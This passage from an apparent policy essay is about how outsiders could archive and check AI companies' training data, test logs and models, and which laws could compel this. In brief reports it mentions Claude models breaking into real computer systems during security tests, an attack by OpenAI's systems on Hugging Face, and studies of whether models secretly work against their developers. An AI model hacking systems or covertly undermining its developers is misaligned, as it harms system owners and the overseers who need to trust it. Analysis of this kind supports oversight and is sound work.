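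Clinical trials mostly avoid these conflicts. Patients sign a consent form that can explain how long the sponsor will keep their data and who may see it. If a patient withdraws from a trial, the FDA requires the sponsor to keep the data it has already collected, because dropping the patients who did badly would bias the result. EU law lets sponsors keep using data they gathered before the withdrawal. The people whose writing is in a web corpus did not sign a consent form, and no company could contact them all.

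Trial data are also easier to de-identify, because a patient's age or postcode is in a known column, whereas a name or address can appear anywhere on a web page. NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), written for the US health department, applies the medical approach to training data. It proposes a repository of de-identified patient records in which each contributing institution documents how it obtained consent, and users of sensitive datasets sign an agreement on how they will use them. These requirements seem workable for hospital records, but they would exclude nearly all of the web.

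### What a manifest proves after deletion

A manifest can often survive when the data behind it can't, but this depends on why the data had to go.

Keeping a list of pirated books by title, date and hash shouldn't infringe copyright, because the list contains none of the authors' prose. The Bartz settlement produced a public list of the works it covered so that authors could look for their own. Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries, identifies its files by hash, so a checker could match an entry in Anthropic's manifest to the exact file in the library's catalogue without possessing the book.

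Personal data needs more care, because a web address may include somebody's name and hashing doesn't hide short pieces of information. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The company could instead mix a secret key into each hash and leave the key with a custodian. For illegal images, the manifest should drop the link and keep only the hash. Child-protection groups already exchange their lists as hashes.

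After a company deletes training data, somebody who has a copy of a deleted file can still use the manifest to show that the company once held it, and its entry for the file can record when the company removed it and under which law. But nobody can use the manifest to search the deleted text for test questions or to see what the model might have learned from it. A company should therefore search data for test questions before deleting it, and archive the results.

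Whether or not the data has been deleted, a manifest also has the weakness that the company writes it and could leave things out. Training logs record how many tokens the model processed, so an auditor could add up the tokens in the manifest's entries, allow for items used more than once, and compare the result with the logged total. This check would reveal an omission as large as a library of pirated books, but not one as small as a single mathematician's drafts.

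## Checking archived material without publishing it

The fourth premise is that outsiders can check a company's records without the records being made public. At least six methods allow this, and in all of them the company or a custodian keeps the files. The methods differ in how much outsiders can see and whom they still have to trust.

| Method | What the outsider sees | What a successful check shows | What the outsider must still trust |
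|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A short string of characters | The file hasn't changed since the company published the hash | That the file was honest and complete to begin with |
| Remote queries | The model's answers | How the connected model behaves | That the company connected the right model |
| Supervised room | Files, on a computer the company controls | What those files contain | That the company loaded all the relevant files |
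| Embedded evaluators | Files, models and some staff | Whether the company's claims fit its internal evidence | That the company didn't steer them away from anything important |
| Secure hardware | A score signed by a chip | A particular model got that score on a particular test | The maker of the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A score and a mathematical proof | The same | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

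### A hash on the day of the announcement

Suppose a company announces that its model answered 65% of a 2,500-question exam correctly, and wants to be able to show later that it hasn't touched the log. It could proceed as follows:

1. Staff put every transcript, mark and setting into one file and add a long random number.
2. They run the file through a public hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
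3. The company publishes the 64 characters beside the score, in a registry that it can't edit.
4. Two years later, the company lets a checker examine the file. The checker computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If anyone has changed even one character since then, the two hashes won't match. The company could swap files undetected only if it had prepared two versions with the same hash in advance. With SHA-256, that would take around 10³⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The random number stops a rival from guessing the contents of a very short log by trial and error, which is how hashed phone numbers can be recovered.

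Suppose the model really scored 61%, and staff rewrote 100 of its wrong answers before step 2. The hash will match at every later check, because it was computed from the altered file. The hash also doesn't require the company to keep the file or show it to anyone.

A company can use a tree of hashes to reveal one transcript without the rest. It hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. For the 12,500 answers that five runs of the exam would produce, the tree has 14 levels. To show that a transcript belonged to the original set, the company hands over the transcript and 14 hashes from the tree. The hashes total less than half a kilobyte. Although the company publishes only one hash, the AI Office could still choose random transcripts to check.

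Hashing costs almost nothing. Even for two terabytes of weights, an ordinary computer would need only an hour or so.

### Questions sent to a model the company runs

A checker can rerun a test by sending the questions over the internet to the model, which the company runs on its own machines. Outside testers have mostly worked this way. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

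*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they also get substantial technical information and some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. At the highest, they can inspect all the model's internal activity and train it further. The paper suggests the lowest level for a minor update and the highest when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

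Token probabilities save checkers from asking a model the same question many times. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, a checker who sees the probabilities can read that figure directly, while one who sees only the answers would still have a margin of error of about 13 points after 50 tries. But the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design, so companies are reluctant to share them.

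Testers also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An archive would relieve this pressure, because tests of a retired model don't have to finish before a launch.

The main weakness of remote queries is that the company could connect a different model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this risk with the Volkswagen scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

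Testers can get around this by signing up as ordinary customers while a model is on sale, but not once it is archived, because it then probably has no other users. A custodian who holds a set of prompts and the model's answers to them from the time of deposit could insert some of those prompts into the middle of the test and check whether the answers match.

### Hiding the weights and the questions

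A remote test also shows the company every question. The tester may want to keep the questions secret so that later models can't train on them. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests therefore tried OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem arises when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to hide. It is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to hide.

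The company's obvious secrets are the model's weights, training methods and data. An evaluator can give the model an ordinary test without access to any of them, but needs the weights, or tools that work on them, to study its internal activity. The company doesn't really need to read the test questions, but it does want to know that evaluators are staying within agreed limits and protecting what they learn. The easiest way to make sure is to monitor everything they do.

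Some companies promise certain customers that they won't keep a record of their queries. A tester can't verify that a company keeps this promise, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic method for doing so. They suggest using a neutral intermediary who can see both sides, confirm which model was tested and pass on only the result. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control over the process.

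Keeping test methods secret from a model's developer can also make the test worse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out an early audit of one of Anthropic's models when METR had a different name. Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that companies often know best how to test their own models, but they think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from better access and more information, without giving up their independence.

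### A room at OpenAI's office

Copyright lawsuits have produced a way to inspect training data without releasing it. In September 2024 OpenAI agreed on a procedure with the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors who had sued it for training on their books. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They couldn't bring in phones or cameras. They could take notes but couldn't copy training data into them.

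The *New York Times* and other newspapers had brought a separate suit, and OpenAI set up virtual machines on which their experts could search the data. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the programs and results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure and original file names, so the experts had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

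The incident suggests that a checker's work on archived material should not exist only on the company's computer. A custodian could keep a copy of the searches and results, and release it to the checker after the company has reviewed it for trade secrets.

A supervised room suits narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a mathematician's drafts are in the corpus. It suits open-ended research less well, because each new idea may require another visit. Reviewers must also rely on the company to load the complete data. The process mostly takes time from the experts who search and the staff who supervise them. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and records of which files a visitor opened, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent the procedure.

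### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside the company for weeks can follow up on surprises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for such access: tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

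In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive it. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

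METR had already been reading Anthropic's confidential documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The review was published five days after the announcement and was based only on the internal version of the risk report, without the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

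The three reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can't see those examples, so they can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is or whether the reviewers read too much into a few cases.

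Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a much deeper study, in which METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The work took roughly half a year of one person's time, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size but a lot for a small non-profit.

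METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own capability index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

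The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why access mattered. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

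The difference also affected a safety decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but they can't work out whether a different analyst would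 have arrived at 1.4.

Just preparing to show records to an outsider can uncover problems. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A review by METR can also prompt a company to correct its own documents. After an earlier assessment, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report, and published its review from before and after the changes.

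Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from auditing a company's books. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, though readers still can't know what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

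### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out a more limited programme with four outside assessors, each covering a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
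| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
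| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users. They can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves each member of the team and pays for computing, but doesn't pay Transluce.

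OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish those results, so the public won't know if the most worrying behaviour appears only in that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

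In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research emphasises its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

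Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and he sees Goodfire's part as closer to contract work than outside evaluation. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

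Both companies' programmes let assessors see current records for a few weeks or months, but neither is an archive. Nothing in the published terms requires OpenAI to keep those records for somebody else to examine in 2028.

### A test that nobody can watch

Secure hardware offers a way to test a model without showing it to the tester or showing the questions to the company. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that runs AI tests in one. It works as follows:

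1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the software that will mark the answers.
2. The enclave starts up from a published set of programs and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the key and the programs.
3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
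4. The enclave decrypts both and takes their hashes. It runs the test in a walled-off area, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't tamper with the rest.
5. The enclave releases one overall score. The hardware signs a second attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and this goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model through an enclave, the enclave checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that it came from the tested model.

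If the model is too large for the enclave, an optional earlier step makes a smaller version by rounding the weights more coarsely, and attests that it came from the original. The auditor then tests the smaller version, which approximates the full model but may score differently.

The prototype ran a rounded version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on an enclave rented from Amazon. For comparison, Schnabl and colleagues ran the same version on an ordinary processor and a more precise version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Each benchmark used 500 prompts.

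| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The model ran almost as fast in the enclave as on an ordinary processor, but the enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the expense came from doing without a GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for the ordinary processor. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. An exam of 2,500 questions with 1,000-token answers would take about 16 days in the enclave and three and a half hours on the GPU, though the enclave run would still cost only about $145.

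Newer GPUs have their own secure modes, which the researchers expect to cut the overhead to about five times. But they note that these GPUs couldn't yet work together in a single enclave, and a model with a trillion weights needs ten or more. The 2025 version of the method could therefore run small models but not frontier ones.

The parties also have to trust the maker of the hardware. Amazon made the hardware used in the prototype, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and would be an awkward choice for testing Claude. The AI company could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that a checker would need to trust only one of them. But each extra enclave is another place the weights could leak from, and researchers have found ways to break into several kinds of enclave.

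A single score also leaves out a lot. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty tasks in the airline benchmark by reading transcripts, which this design would have withheld. An enclave could release transcripts too, but the company would want to inspect them first, which would expose the auditor's questions. Tests that need web search are also difficult, because the weights could leak through any outside connection.

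Unlike hashing, an enclave can prevent staff from rewriting the answers. If the company runs its original test in one, the hardware signs the score as soon as the test ends. As with advance registration, though, the company could practise privately first.

### Proof without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look identical. The friend repeatedly hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Each time, someone who can see the colours says whether the balls have changed places. Someone guessing would be right 40 times in a row less than once in a trillion attempts, so after 40 correct answers the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but never learns which is red.

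For an AI model, the company would first publish a hash of the weights. It would then run the test and produce a proof that running the stated calculation on weights with that hash gave the reported answers. Anyone could check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The proof would establish the hashed model's score, but the company would need a further proof with each answer it gave customers to show that they were using the same model.

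The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which was already slow. The main proposals have also concentrated on hiding the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two leading ones assume the company can see the whole audit, so they do nothing to hide the tester's questions from the company. For now, such proofs are realistic for small models, or for simple sums such as adding up a column of marks.

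### Audit or replication

Advocates of open science can fairly object that a check by approved insiders is an audit rather than a replication. Readers of an audit rely on the auditor's judgement, while a replication lets a reader who doubts the result go through the evidence or gather new evidence independently. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict of METR's study of Anthropic without the evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public transparency.

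Defenders of restricted access can reasonably compare it to medicine. Readers of a paper based on YODA's data can't see that data either, but most people would still call the work a reanalysis. The comparison depends, however, on three features of the best trial platforms that the AI arrangements mostly lack.

The first is independent approval. YODA, not the drug company, decides who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a researcher whom neither company wants has nowhere else to apply. OpenAI also approves individual members of Transluce's team.

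Researchers must also be free to publish. YODA's users can publish the tables and charts behind their conclusions. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but had to withhold most of the evidence it considered most informative. Transluce can't publish any results on OpenAI's internal models. The right to disclose that a redaction affected the findings is a valuable protection against misleading reports, but readers still can't analyse the evidence that was removed.

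Finally, more than one team has to be able to check the same claim, as YODA allows. OpenAI has four assessors, but each is studying a different subject. Only METR has published findings based on the deepest access at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which allows some comparison between companies, but METR did all the checking.

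By these standards, the 2026 arrangements are audits. Audits can still be useful. The FDA's recalculations are audits too, and they probably catch more errors than outside academics do. Unlike the auditors in the 2026 arrangements, though, the FDA chooses what to examine and doesn't need the company's permission to come back.

Evaluation logs could meet all three conditions fairly soon. An independent panel could approve requests, and researchers could work in a secure room or on a remote computer, then publish their tables after a narrow check for hazardous material and secret test questions. The conditions are harder to meet for weights because each additional team adds some risk of theft. Better enclaves would let a company admit more testers because it wouldn't have to trust them as much. In the meantime, Anthropic could let a second team, chosen by someone else, examine the evidence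 it redacted from METR's study to see whether that team also arrives at a factor of two.

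## Who could require an archive, and with what penalty

The fifth premise is that someone can compel AI companies to keep records and show them. Drug regulators have this power because a company cannot sell a drug without their approval. If the company has lost its trial data or refuses to hand them over, the regulator can withhold approval without proving that the missing data were unfavourable.

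A fine is usually a weaker threat because somebody has to discover that records are missing, bring a case and show that the company had a duty to keep them. The company can also weigh the likely fine against the embarrassment it would avoid by deleting the records. Several bodies have some leverage over AI companies, but most can withhold only things the companies can do without.

### Grants, computing time and contracts

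Public funders could copy NIH and require anyone who trains or tests a model with a grant to submit a plan for keeping and sharing records. This would work for universities, but it would barely affect frontier companies because they pay for their own research.

Public computing time gives more leverage over universities because few can afford large clusters of their own. Conditions on its use could also fill a gap in the law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' rules, notes that New York's law exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and universities engaged in academic research. Empire AI could make archiving a condition of using its machines.

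Procurement affects the companies directly. A health service that buys an AI model could require the supplier to keep the exact version it sold, and the logs behind any score in its bid, until some years after the contract ends. The buyer may need these to investigate if the model harms a patient. But only a few companies sell frontier models, so a buyer that badly wants one has little power to insist on unusual terms. The contract would also give outside researchers no rights unless the buyer thought to include them.

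### AlphaFold 3 and the limits of a journal

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), one of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, asked for the code repeatedly during the review and did not get it.

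GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind had offered a web server that returned predictions for the molecules people submitted. Outsiders could use it for some new tests, but they could not inspect the model or be sure it would stay the same.

*Nature* defended itself in an editorial, arguing that publishing papers from private companies helps researchers share and verify knowledge, and that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code. A critic in *Undark* asked how anyone could verify the research without the tools to do so. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay from ASBMB, a society of biochemists, says that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to cite biosecurity, though DeepMind had never explicitly given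 that reason.

Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, reported that the licence allowed only non-commercial use and that researchers had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days. By comparison, Siebert's team had waited months for European trial data. DeepMind therefore gave researchers the weights fairly quickly without releasing them to everyone, but it decided for itself who qualified.

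The protest probably did more than the journal to bring this about. *Nature* could have required the code before accepting the paper, but it had little leverage after publication. Even a strict journal can only refuse a paper, and a company can publish its results elsewhere. ASBMB's essay suggests that DeepMind could have announced the model in a blog post, as OpenAI had done with its video generator Sora. Anthropic published Fable 5.1's scores on its own website, and OpenAI did the same with its account of the Navier–Stokes work.

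NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a reproducibility checklist but lets them withhold code if they give a reason. A stricter conference rule would improve the papers that companies choose to submit, but companies would still publish their biggest product claims elsewhere.

### What economics journals get by insisting

Economists have fewer alternatives, because their careers depend heavily on a few journals. For years, several of these journals have required authors to supply a replication package containing the data and code behind a paper. Authors can usually leave out confidential data if they explain how others can apply for access.

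Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, downloaded all 4,452 available packages for articles published since 2000 in five leading journals. They did not have to persuade any author to share data, whereas the researchers who requested data from ordinary clinical trials rarely got it.

A language model then tried to reproduce each article's calculations and compared the results with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). A flagged article didn't necessarily reach the wrong conclusion, because an article may contain hundreds of numbers, a mismatch in an appendix counts, and the model may have misread some of the code.

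The workflow also tested how much the results depended on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit, such as one person or one country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Again, this was not necessarily the estimate that the article's argument depended on.

The journals' rule got authors to file their packages but didn't ensure that the packages matched the articles. To check this, somebody still had to run them, and until recently that was the laborious part. Earlier studies of reproducibility covered dozens or hundreds of articles. Schwartz and colleagues cite another 2026 project, by Muravyev, which used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases and re-estimated 1,005 of them on later data.

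Automated checking makes it less likely that researchers would neglect an AI archive as they have neglected the clinical trial platforms. If a model can do the first pass, a small team could check every log in an archive. The files would have to be in a standard form, though, and the team would still have to sort real errors from false alarms. If each of the 3,460 flagged articles took two hours to sort, one person would need nearly four years to finish.

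The saving applies mainly to recalculation. Economics data are small and the code usually runs on an ordinary computer, whereas rerunning an AI experiment requires the model and often a lot of computing. Evaluation logs are much more like the economics packages, so automated checkers could use them more cheaply than any other part of an archive. A checker should preferably use a model from a company other than the one that produced the logs. Schwartz worked on the economics project as a contractor for Anthropic, which matters little for economics articles but would matter much more for Claude's test results.

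### The clause New York repealed

Most AI results are never submitted to a journal, so a general duty to archive them would need a law. New York briefly had a law that came close, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, required them to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

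The clause covered only tests for critical harms, such as help with a biological weapon, so a company could have thrown away the logs of a coding benchmark. It applied only "as and when reasonably possible". It also didn't require the company to keep the weights, so after it retired the model, a third party with the records would have known how to repeat the test but might have had no model to test.

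The Act also gave third parties no right to see the test records. It let state officials demand the company's safety protocol, which described its testing methods, but did not let them demand the test results. An earlier version in the New York State Senate would have required an annual outside audit with access to unredacted material. Cooley describes the signed law as containing this audit requirement, but the text AGORA reproduces does not include one.

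The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general could sue, so a researcher who suspected that a company had destroyed its records could only complain.

Hochul had signed the Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* removes the replication clause by replacing the whole article with one modelled on California's law. Large developers must instead publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. If they redact anything from a published document, they must keep the redacted text for five years.

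That duty need not cover the logs. If a company publishes a two-page summary of 10,000 test runs, the runs were never in the document, so the company hasn't redacted them. The penalties have also fallen, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They apply to companies that fail to publish a required document, make misleading statements, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework, but the list doesn't include failing to keep the redacted text.

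From January 2027, the new version bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The amendment also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require test records by rule, without a new statute. Companies would probably challenge such a rule, since legislators had just removed a similar clause.

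### California and the EU

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It imposes the same five-year duty to keep redacted text and, like New York's amended law, does not require audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Cooley, California protects employees who report violations or catastrophic risks, while New York dropped its special protection for AI workers. This difference matters for an archive because an employee may be the only person who can report that a company left a test run out of its records.

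Illinois may go further. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the state's legislature has passed SB 315, a bill that requires independent audits. An auditor could ask to see logs, which at least gives the company a reason to keep them.

The EU has the longest retention period and the largest penalty. A company that signs the code of practice must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for ten years after releasing a model, and the AI Office can ask for it. The AI Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

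The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. This is the closest current law comes to a drug regulator's power. But the Commission normally acts after a model has gone on sale and has to justify its decision, whereas a drug company has to make its case before it can sell the drug. The right to test a model is of little use if the company has deleted it, and the code's ten-year rule doesn't cover the weights.

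### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed provisions on records. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the July text described here, but it shows how a federal archive duty might work. It places developers in tiers. Large developers, meaning those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual outside audit. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company could require the auditor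 to read the records on its premises and could restrict copying and even note-taking.

Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The company and the assessor would each keep the assessor's unredacted reports and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Because the assessor is a separate organisation, this amounts to a limited form of deposit. Government officials could ask to see the reports and materials, and could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. None of the state laws provides for such a repeat check.

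Evaluation logs would probably count as supporting materials if an assessor's finding depended on them. It is less clear that weights would count, because the assessor would normally test a model without taking a copy. If they did not, officials who ordered a repeat test three years later might find that the model no longer existed.

Another weakness of the July text is that its penalty of up to $1 million a day covers most of the rules on assessments but not the duties to keep records and show them to officials. This looks like a drafting slip, because the list of rules it covers includes a subsection that places no duty on developers. A court could still order a company to obey the record-keeping rule, but the order wouldn't restore files the company had already deleted.

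The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying the order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. Missing records, which hurt a company in drug approval, could therefore help it here by leaving the government with less evidence for its case.

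Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change this by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. A regulator with that power could refuse to consider a model submitted without its logs, much as the FDA can refuse an application with unusable data. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, officials could already make informal approval of American companies' models depend on records, but researchers could hardly rely on an unwritten practice that the next administration might drop. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

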